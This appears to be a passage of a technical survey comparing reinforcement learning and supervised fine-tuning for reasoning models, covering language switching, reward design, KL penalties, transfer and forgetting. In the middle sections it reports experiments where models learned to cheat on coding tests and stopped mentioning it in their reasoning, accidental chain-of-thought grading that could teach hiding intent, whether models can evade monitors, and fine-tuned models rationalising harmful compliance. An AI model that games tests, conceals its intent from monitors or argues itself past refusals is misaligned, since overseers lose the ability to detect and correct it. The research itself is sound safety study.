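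Keeping a model in one language can reduce its accuracy much more when it reasons better in another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian, rewarding only correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's replies fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. RL reinforced reasoning in English because it solved more problems.

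Harder problems made the switch more likely. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school problems still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean, but that share fell to 14.5% when the training set included harder problems too. In the Ukrainian experiment, a language reward almost completely prevented the switch, but the model lost some of the gain in accuracy.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) cites a more optimistic result, in which a language reward restored language consistency in a small model without reducing its accuracy. The result comes from *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), but the figures in that paper don't support such a strong claim. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai to train two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A reply got −1 if its format was wrong or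 any of it was in the wrong language. Otherwise, a wrong answer got 0 and a right answer got between 1 and 2, depending on how well the intermediate results matched those in the model's own English solution.

| Training | 1.5B model: correct | 1.5B model: right language | 7B model: correct | 7B model: right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 6.0% | 58.6% | 8.3% |
| RL, correct answers only | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% | 0% |
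| RL, small language bonus | 46.8% | 0% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| RL, strict language penalty, one round | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| RL, strict language penalty, two rounds | 42.7% | 99.5% | 61.8% | 99.4% |

After one round with the strict penalty, the smaller model was no less accurate than the untrained model. Compared with RL that rewarded only correct answers, the smaller model lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy and the larger model about 9. Without the bonus for matching the English solution, the smaller model lost 18 points. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on who reads the reasoning. The model trained only for correct answers is more accurate, but someone who needs an explanation in Thai can't use it.

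The small language bonus follows the design that Mistral used for its Magistral model. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that Magistral became much more consistent with little loss of performance, but the same kind of bonus failed completely on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The size of the bonus suggests why. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a right answer earned 0.9 and the right language earned 0.1. If the model is right with probability $p_E$ when it reasons in English and $p_T$ when it reasons in the target language, English earns more whenever

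$$0.9\,p_E > 0.9\,p_T + 0.1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_E - p_T > 0.11$$

For the smaller model, the gap was about 18 points, so switching to English increased its total reward despite the bonus. The threshold is only a rough guide. The larger model still used Japanese and Thai about 90% of the time, even though it was 16 to 19 points less accurate in them than the model trained only for correct answers. It switched completely from Korean to English.

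A stricter rule can leave the model with too few successes to learn from. *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all correct. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Think Natively* gave a correct answer in the right language only 3.9% of the time. At that rate, 73% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, and an all-or-nothing reward has no effect in those groups. The separate −1 for the wrong language avoids this problem, because the model can learn which language to use before it can answer correctly.

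Some models keep reasoning in the target language without a language reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used SFT to teach Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek, then ran GRPO with several rewards. About 98% of its chains of thought on Greek questions remained in Greek, with or without a language reward. SFT had already made English reasoning rare, so RL probably had few chances to reinforce it if it worked better. The run was also short, with 16,000 rollouts, and they trained only one model with each reward.

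The format reward made more difference in this experiment. After SFT, 24.1% of replies lacked the answer line the prompt asked for. RL reduced this to 2.5%. The figure was 22.1% for a control model trained on random rewards, so the improvement came from what the reward measured.

A reward for the form of the text can be easy to cheat. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their reward against 28 kinds of cheating and found that a draft version gave full marks to fluent Greek reasoning that contained no calculation. They then required each chain of thought to include at least one intermediate value other than the final answer.

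### A very large penalty for mixed languages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher approach that NVIDIA used during RLHF. The reward model's scores had no fixed range, so a fixed penalty could have been too small to matter. Instead, if the prompt was entirely in English and the reply contained any non-English tokens, in either the reasoning or the answer, NVIDIA gave the reply the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

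GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so such a large penalty also affects replies that don't mix languages. Suppose seven English replies score 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2, and a mixed-language reply would have scored 1 without the penalty. If the lowest score in the batch is −2, the mixed reply gets −12 instead.

| Reply | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
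| Best English reply | +1.79 | +0.61 |
| Worst English reply | −1.79 | +0.14 |
| Mixed-language reply | 0 | −2.62 |

The penalty strongly discourages mixing, but in this group it also makes the worst English reply more likely and removes most of the difference between good and bad English replies. These side effects occur only in groups that contain a mixed reply, so they become rarer as mixing does. The penalty has no effect if all eight replies mix languages.

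### Length limits and penalties

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount, $\lambda$, from the reward for each token. A step of $n$ tokens then raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than $\lambda n$. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, a 1,000-token check of the working has to add more than 10 percentage points. The penalty also breaks ties between replies, so reply B ("42") now gets a higher reward than reply A ("The answer is 42."). Any shorthand that the model can still follow likewise gets a higher reward than a full sentence.

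A hard length limit has no effect on short replies, but a reply that exceeds it usually loses all its reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* set the limit at 12,000 tokens during RLHF. If the reasoning didn't finish within the limit, the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score. The reward model also gave higher scores to less wordy answers. Together, these made replies shorter and less repetitive, and the models did better in mathematics and coding tests.

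A token limit that is too low can prevent the model from learning anything except how to finish within it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off about 90% of the replies. Their reward treated an unfinished reply as wrong, so the model learned to finish and to format its answer, but got very little feedback on the mathematics. They raised the limit to 1,536. DeepSeek saw a similar effect at a much larger scale when it doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. The model's accuracy and reply length both jumped.

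A limit on tokens also favours some languages over others. In the models Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested, Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same limit leaves room for less than half as much reasoning in Greek. This creates another incentive for a model to switch to English.

### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty is the most general of these constraints, because it discourages any departure from the reference model without specifying what is wrong with the text. It is equivalent on average to adding a small reward for each token:

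$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The term is negative when the model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. It applies to the chain of thought as well as the answer, even if the rest of the reward depends only on the answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages even though DeepSeek used a KL penalty. The penalty's low weight, $\beta$ = 0.001, helps to explain why. Suppose the toy model comes to start every reply with "答案", which the reference model does 2% of the time. At that weight, the penalty is 0.001 × ln 50 ≈ 0.004, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

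DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. If the probability of "答案" starts at 2% and doubles between replacements, it reaches 64% after five rounds. The KL divergence for this choice never exceeds 0.21 when measured from the current reference, but it reaches 1.86 when measured from the original one. Replacing the reference therefore slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually go. A fixed reference would limit drift more firmly but also hold back the reward. Nemotron-Cascade and *LANG* are among the recipes with no KL penalty.

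Staying close to the reference model's wording can also make reasoning less informative. In June 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute reported an experiment with programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described ways to cheat on the tests and asked the model not to use them. The reward depended on passing the tests, so the models learned to cheat anyway.

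Without a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32B usually wrote about its cheating in its chain of thought. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, it still cheated, but its reasoning looked much more like the reference model's and often didn't mention the cheating. This result held across three random seeds. Qwen-2.5-32B often didn't mention its cheating even without the penalty, and the share of cases where it didn't rose to nearly 100% with the penalty.

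The KL-regularised optimum shows how this can happen. It keeps replies with equal rewards at their starting odds, and under an answer-only reward, that applies to all the chains of thought that lead to the same answer $a$:

$$\pi_\star(z \mid x, a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, a)$$

For any given action, the model's reasoning has the same distribution as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model cheats in 1.1% of replies, 1% without mentioning it and 0.1% after discussing it. If RL raises cheating to nearly 100%, about 91% of replies will cheat without mentioning it. The formula shows that a KL penalty can preserve the reference model's tendency not to mention a behaviour, even when RL makes that behaviour much more common. It doesn't explain why the models described their cheating more often without the KL penalty.

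Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved how often the reasoning and the code disagreed. The researchers also tried a penalty of 0.5 for reasoning that didn't match the code, compared with a reward of 4 for cheating successfully, and the mismatch largely disappeared. This second result is harder to interpret because the AI judge that applied the penalty also measured the outcome, so the model may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this judge scores well.

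The experiment used only three kinds of cheating, all easy enough to use without reasoning first. If a model has to use its chain of thought to work out how to cheat, the reward favours text about cheating and may outweigh the KL penalty.

### Graders that read the reasoning

A grader can penalise qualities that are hard to define in a program, such as confusing or unsafe writing. DeepSeek used two reward models in the last stage of training R1. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron-Cascade scored only the final answer when the reasoning finished in time.

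Penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning creates the conflict that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, unless the penalty also stops the bad behaviour. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that training a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought doesn't remove all the misbehaviour and can teach the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

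OpenAI and Anthropic have both since disclosed that they did this by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs, and reported in May 2026 that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence that OpenAI gave for its conclusion that the effect was probably small:

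- Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two versions of the latter with slightly different prompts agreed with each other.
- A test of how well monitors can detect behaviour from the reasoning gave similar scores throughout the affected part of training.
- OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference on that test. It didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
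- OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning in several experiments, and the amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected rollouts than any of the released models.

Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. Its main criticism is that these tests could miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader gave only those a lower score. They would make up just 15 of every million rollouts in the run. The review's figure of 150 appears to be an arithmetic error. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its average scores on both of OpenAI's measures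 stayed the same.

Whether such a weak signal matters depends on how much training the model had, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens. In a run of that size, if the reasoning changed 1% of the grades in the affected 1.5% of rollouts, the error would have influenced training on 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the model had learned to suppress something concerning. It also noted that OpenAI's deliberate experiments covered other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds, and that rare admissions of bad intentions might change at a different rate.

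Anthropic's error affected a larger share of training. Graders had access to the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced this to tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training.

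A grader's access to a model's chain of thought doesn't show that the chain of thought affected the reward. A program that checks a finished spreadsheet would score the spreadsheet the same regardless, but a model that grades the whole transcript might give a lower score if the chain of thought includes a plan to cheat. Developers can test for this by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the score changes.

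Fixing these errors wouldn't guarantee informative reasoning. Redwood argues that other influences may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Later models can inherit misleading reasoning through SFT on the outputs of earlier ones. Rewards for the final answer can also change how a model writes its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

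If a model could change its reasoning at will, it might hide its intentions from a monitor without any training to do so. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tests this ability on more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence.

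The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. An automated search found prompts that made models comply more often, but these prompts helped little with new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

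Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control decreased as models reasoned for longer and with RL. The control score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during RL training in mathematics. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why control is so low or whether it will remain low in more capable models.

The test only indirectly measures whether a model could evade a monitor. Writing without capital letters is a different skill from leaving out an incriminating plan, and a model with a goal of its own might behave differently from one following an arbitrary instruction. Models can also control some features of their reasoning much better than others. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave their original Qwen model questions in Greek and told it to reason in English, it always did. When they told it to reason in Greek, it never wrote a chain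 of thought that was almost entirely Greek.

Training can change text that instructions barely affect. In *Think Natively*, telling the 1.5-billion-parameter model which language to use raised its consistency in the five training languages from 6.0% to only 12.6%. RL with the strict language penalty raised it to 99.2%. Low scores on OpenAI's test therefore offer some reassurance about what models can hide on request, but they don't show what a model would learn to hide if it were rewarded for doing so.

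## Which method carries over better to new tasks

Developers can train a model on only a small share of the tasks that people will give it, so they want training on one task to help with others. Researchers call tests that resemble the training tasks *in-distribution* and tests that differ from them *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Doing well on in-distribution tests doesn't guarantee doing well on OOD tests. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO improved small models' translations of Swiss legal texts more than SFT on the same sentence pairs did. But the test texts were also Swiss legal texts, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

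### One rule in training, another in the test

The common view that RL transfers better comes largely from an experiment by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. Its actions were compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the OOD test.

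Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with SFT, then trained that checkpoint further with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Test under the new rule | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
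| Navigation, streets shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The card scores count whole games, and the navigation scores count single steps.)

Most of the gap comes from SFT's losses. In the text version of navigation, SFT lost 79.5 points, while RL gained 11. The SFT model may have kept answering "northeast" when the task accepted only left and right, which would make almost every step wrong.

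On the training prompts, a model that uses the rule in the prompt writes the same equations as one that always counts a jack as 10, so the two get the same SFT loss and the same reward. Which kind of model training produces therefore depends on the starting model and on how each method changes it.

RL gained much more when the rule stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on black cards, RL raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. Part of this gap isn't about transfer, because SFT never matched RL on the image version of the card game even under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings didn't change that.

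Several features of the experiments limit how widely the claim in the paper's title applies. RL worked only after SFT. When Chu and colleagues started RL from the original model, every run failed because the model's rambling replies contained nothing the checker could score. RL also couldn't restore OOD performance from a checkpoint that had gone through too much SFT. And the RL-trained model got feedback from the checker and could try again. RL raised the OOD score in the text card game by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one.

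*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast on new combinations of familiar parts. SFT tended to copy combinations that were frequent in training, and RL avoided this.

### A dip and a recovery

Later work moved from games to mathematics, where developers do a lot of their training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were strong in mathematics. They devised a Transferability Index to measure how far gains in one field carry over to others, and found that only some of the models had improved in other fields. Later papers cite this work as evidence that SFT on mathematics transfers poorly.

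Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, think that such studies often stopped training too early. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right answer. After one pass through the data, which took 80 steps, they saw the familiar large gain in mathematics with little or no gain elsewhere. They then continued training for eight passes. The table gives averages over three runs.

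| Training steps | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tokens per science reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

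The model gained more than 20 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from training on mathematics alone. (Ren and colleagues give its starting score as 41.8% here but 44.1% in their main results.) Training on coding problems instead also raised its mathematics and science scores.

The last column suggests that during the dip, after 20 steps, the model had learned to write at great length but not to reach an answer. Its replies averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably ran out of space. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 repeatedly wrote that its approach was hopeless, never tried another, and hit the limit. At step 640 it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found that two methods gave different results, and went back to fix the error.

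Repeating demonstrations improved transfer in tests by Ren and colleagues, whereas it should have made transfer worse if SFT mainly memorised them. With the number of steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for a single pass through 20,000. Eight passes through 20,000 examples, with larger batches, did better than either. They saw broad signs of overfitting only when they trained for 16 passes at a constant learning rate, twice the original.

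*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern. In its experiments with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen-2.5-7B, OOD performance peaked early in SFT and then declined, and neither training loss nor test loss showed when it peaked. Subsequent RL restored most of the lost performance but did not raise it to a fundamentally higher level. The two studies used different models and probably different data, so there is no general rule about when to stop SFT, and developers have to measure OOD performance throughout training.

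### The demonstrations and the starting model

Ren and colleagues also trained the same model on four datasets of equal size. Three used the same mathematics questions, and the fourth used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
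| Long reasoning and solution by Qwen3-32B | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions by people, of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human solutions often skipped steps, and training on them lowered every score in the table, including the one for mathematics. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the solutions. Another possible reason is that Qwen3-32B writes more like Qwen3-14B than people do, so its demonstrations contain fewer of the improbable tokens that hurt mathematics training in earlier experiments.

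Countdown is very similar to the card game that Chu and colleagues used. In their experiment, SFT made the model worse at the same game with a different rule, whereas SFT on long reasoning about Countdown improved performance in science and coding. The Countdown demonstrations contain no science, so the model must have learned something about method, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. The two experiments used different models and tests, but together they make it hard to attribute the card-game failure to SFT itself, since the card-game demonstrations had no long reasoning.

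Weaker models learned much less from the same mathematics data.

| Base model | Mathematics, before and after | Coding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% → 56.2% | 9.1% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% → 86.2% | 20.6% → 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% → 90.1% | 29.1% → 31.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% → 95.1% | 37.5% → 55.1% |

The smallest model got worse even at mathematics, although it improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Its replies to science questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training. On one problem it found the right candidates early, but then it imitated careful checking without doing any, writing "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space.

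Model size isn't the only factor. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these models but started out weaker in mathematics than all of them, and training on the Countdown data raised its MATH-500 score by less than a point.

### Harmful requests

The long reasoning that helped with science also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies.

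| Training | Replies that fully complied | Replies that talked themselves into it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Solutions without long reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The last column shows how many chains of thought contained several phrases like "for educational purposes". The trained model typically noted that the request was dangerous, found a justification, and then answered with warnings. The demonstrations were correct solutions to mathematics problems, unlike the insecure code and bad advice that caused broad misalignment in earlier experiments. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, and treated its own tendency to refuse as one.

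Better skill at writing complete answers probably doesn't explain why the trained model complied with more harmful requests. The model trained without long reasoning scored higher on open-ended requests than the one trained with it, yet it complied with only a few more harmful requests than the base model did. The phrase count is cruder evidence. It rose and fell with compliance across checkpoints, but this doesn't prove that the justifications caused the compliance.

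These were base models, and a developer would normally add safety training afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show that RL is safer, because Ren and colleagues' RL comparison covers reasoning and general abilities but not harmful requests.

### Examples that the model can't solve

In GRPO, a question provides no training signal when its rollouts are all right or all wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this accidental filter explains much of RL's better transfer, because it keeps the hardest examples from affecting the model. SFT has no such filter, and its strongest updates come from the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

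They tested the idea on models that read images. One task was to name the object in a photograph, with paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects as an OOD test. The researchers had the model answer each training question eight times and called the question easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the changes in accuracy were:

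| Training examples | Photographs | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 |
| Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 |
| Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 |

SFT scored lower than GRPO when trained on the full dataset, but higher once the hard examples, only 13.5% of the data, were removed. Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, the 7B model scored 57.62% after SFT on everything, 59.48% after GRPO and 62.10% after SFT without the hard examples. Sorting the data and running SFT also took about a fifth as long as GRPO on the photograph task.

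Gekhman and colleagues found something similar with facts, where SFT on answers that the model couldn't give damaged what it already knew. But the filter doesn't explain all of GRPO's advantage. SFT on easy and medium examples had a higher OOD average than SFT on medium ones alone, so leaving out easy questions, as GRPO effectively does, isn't what helps. Most of these runs trained only a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the 3B model, GRPO scored 50.6% on the artistic versions, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples and 35.0% for SFT on the full dataset.

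### Matching the data and the number of attempts

Ren and colleagues' main experiments show that SFT can transfer, but not that it transfers better than RL. To compare the two, they also ran GRPO, an RL method, on the same base model with the same questions, batch size and number of updates (640), though not the same total computation. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 63.3% in science against 51.2% for the better of two GRPO runs, and 55.1% against 44.0% in coding. The results for general abilities were mixed.

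SFT had an advantage in its training data, separate from the loss, because a stronger model had written its demonstrations, while GRPO had only the base model's own attempts. Comparing how many points each method gained in science per point gained in mathematics does not reliably correct for this, because the ranking depends on the mathematics test. With MATH-500 as the mathematics test, SFT gained 1.1 points in science per point in mathematics and GRPO gained 0.8. With the 2024 AIME, SFT gained 0.4 and GRPO gained 1.4. Any index that divides one gain by another could have the same problem.

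Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of text each method gets to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL raised the average on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question did worse than RL, but RL had used eight rollouts per question. So they gave SFT more:

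- With as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL.
- With another 98,000 or so *wrong* solutions as demonstrations, which matched the total number of rollouts, SFT drew level. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions still contain useful steps.
- With the same total, but 90% of the text from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

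An AI labelled the solutions with 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. On the other benchmarks, models trained on these larger datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

The best SFT result depended on RL, because the RL-trained model wrote most of the demonstrations. A developer would have to run RL first to copy its results this way. SFT can evidently reproduce behavior learned through RL, but this doesn't show that SFT could have produced that behavior without RL.

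Some of the measured transfer may also reflect how the models format their answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the RL-trained model 45.7, and the model fine-tuned on text from Qwen3-14B 1.1. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of that model's replies. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same base model with a different set-up. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL gained on average.

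In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared SFT and RL using only the model's own attempts as training data. Each question asked the model to apply a series of filters and calculations to a range of whole numbers and give a single number as the answer. The SFT method was *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, in which the base model attempts each question many times and is then trained on the correct attempts. The RL method was GRPO. Both started from Qwen3-4B and used the same questions and checking program. On the easy and mixed questions, both also had 19,200 rollouts. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of questions but only one for GRPO, and wrote down the main predictions before training. The base model scored 67.3% on new problems of the same kind.

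| Training questions | SFT on the model's own correct replies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy ones | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed ones that the model solved only sometimes | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The last row tests whether GRPO did better only because it ignores some questions. SFT on the remaining questions didn't catch up, although Chaudhry had predicted it would, so choosing the right questions isn't always enough for SFT to match GRPO. This doesn't contradict the harm that Lu and colleagues found in hard examples, because their demonstrations included answers the model never gave, which rejection sampling can't produce.

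Training on newly sampled replies explains part of the remaining gap. When Chaudhry sampled new replies from the partly trained model in three rounds, SFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points in the last row. GRPO samples new replies at each of its 300 steps and also learns from wrong replies, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

It is less clear whether this lead carries over to a different kind of problem. On longer and harder versions of the task, GRPO scored 3 to 8 points higher than SFT, but 26% to 48% of its replies hit the length limit, compared with 10% to 15% for SFT. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

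Lu and colleagues also compared GRPO to SFT on the model's own correct replies. They trained on school questions with images and tested on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The 7B model averaged 53.1% with GRPO and 53.2% with SFT. On the benchmark with the widest range of subjects, GRPO was ahead by 1.6 points for the 7B model and 1.1 points for the 3B model.

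## Which method disturbs the rest of the model less

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. Researchers call this *forgetting*, or *catastrophic forgetting* when it is severe. Training harder on the new task usually causes more forgetting, so a fair comparison of SFT and RL should use models that have learned the new task equally well.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with correct demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and coding.

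They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As RL improved the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached the same accuracy only by lowering those scores much more, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The trade-off was the same when they repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

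A model can score badly on an old benchmark only because it now formats its answers differently. To check for a deeper change, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the original model, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT-trained model 0.56.

### Forgetting follows distance from the start

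The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the *new* task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

They call this relationship an *empirical forgetting law*. It is convenient because a developer can measure it without any data from the old tasks.

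Testing the law takes many runs, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained a simple network to name a digit when shown a handwritten one, and counted any answer with the right parity as correct. For an image of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it became at this. They collected about 500 runs for each training method, counting checkpoints saved partway through. When they plotted forgetting against KL, SFT and RL followed the same curve. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models.

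KL in the other direction was almost as good a predictor in the digit task, with an R² of 0.93, so the results give little reason to prefer one direction. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

Three further experiments with the digit task tested whether the distance matters more than the method:

- *Different demonstrations.* One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The two gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same curve of forgetting against KL.
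- *The closest correct demonstrations.* For each image, the researchers took the network's original probabilities, removed the wrong digits and rescaled the rest. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot *less* than RL.
- *RL's own output.* SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

In this task, SFT causes more forgetting than RL only when its labels are far from what the model would have answered. This doesn't prove that KL on the new task causes forgetting, because a model could change a lot on old prompts while barely changing on new ones. KL on the new task is probably a good proxy for how much training changed the parameters that the old and new tasks share. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a mechanism to explain the link.

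### On-policy text or negative examples

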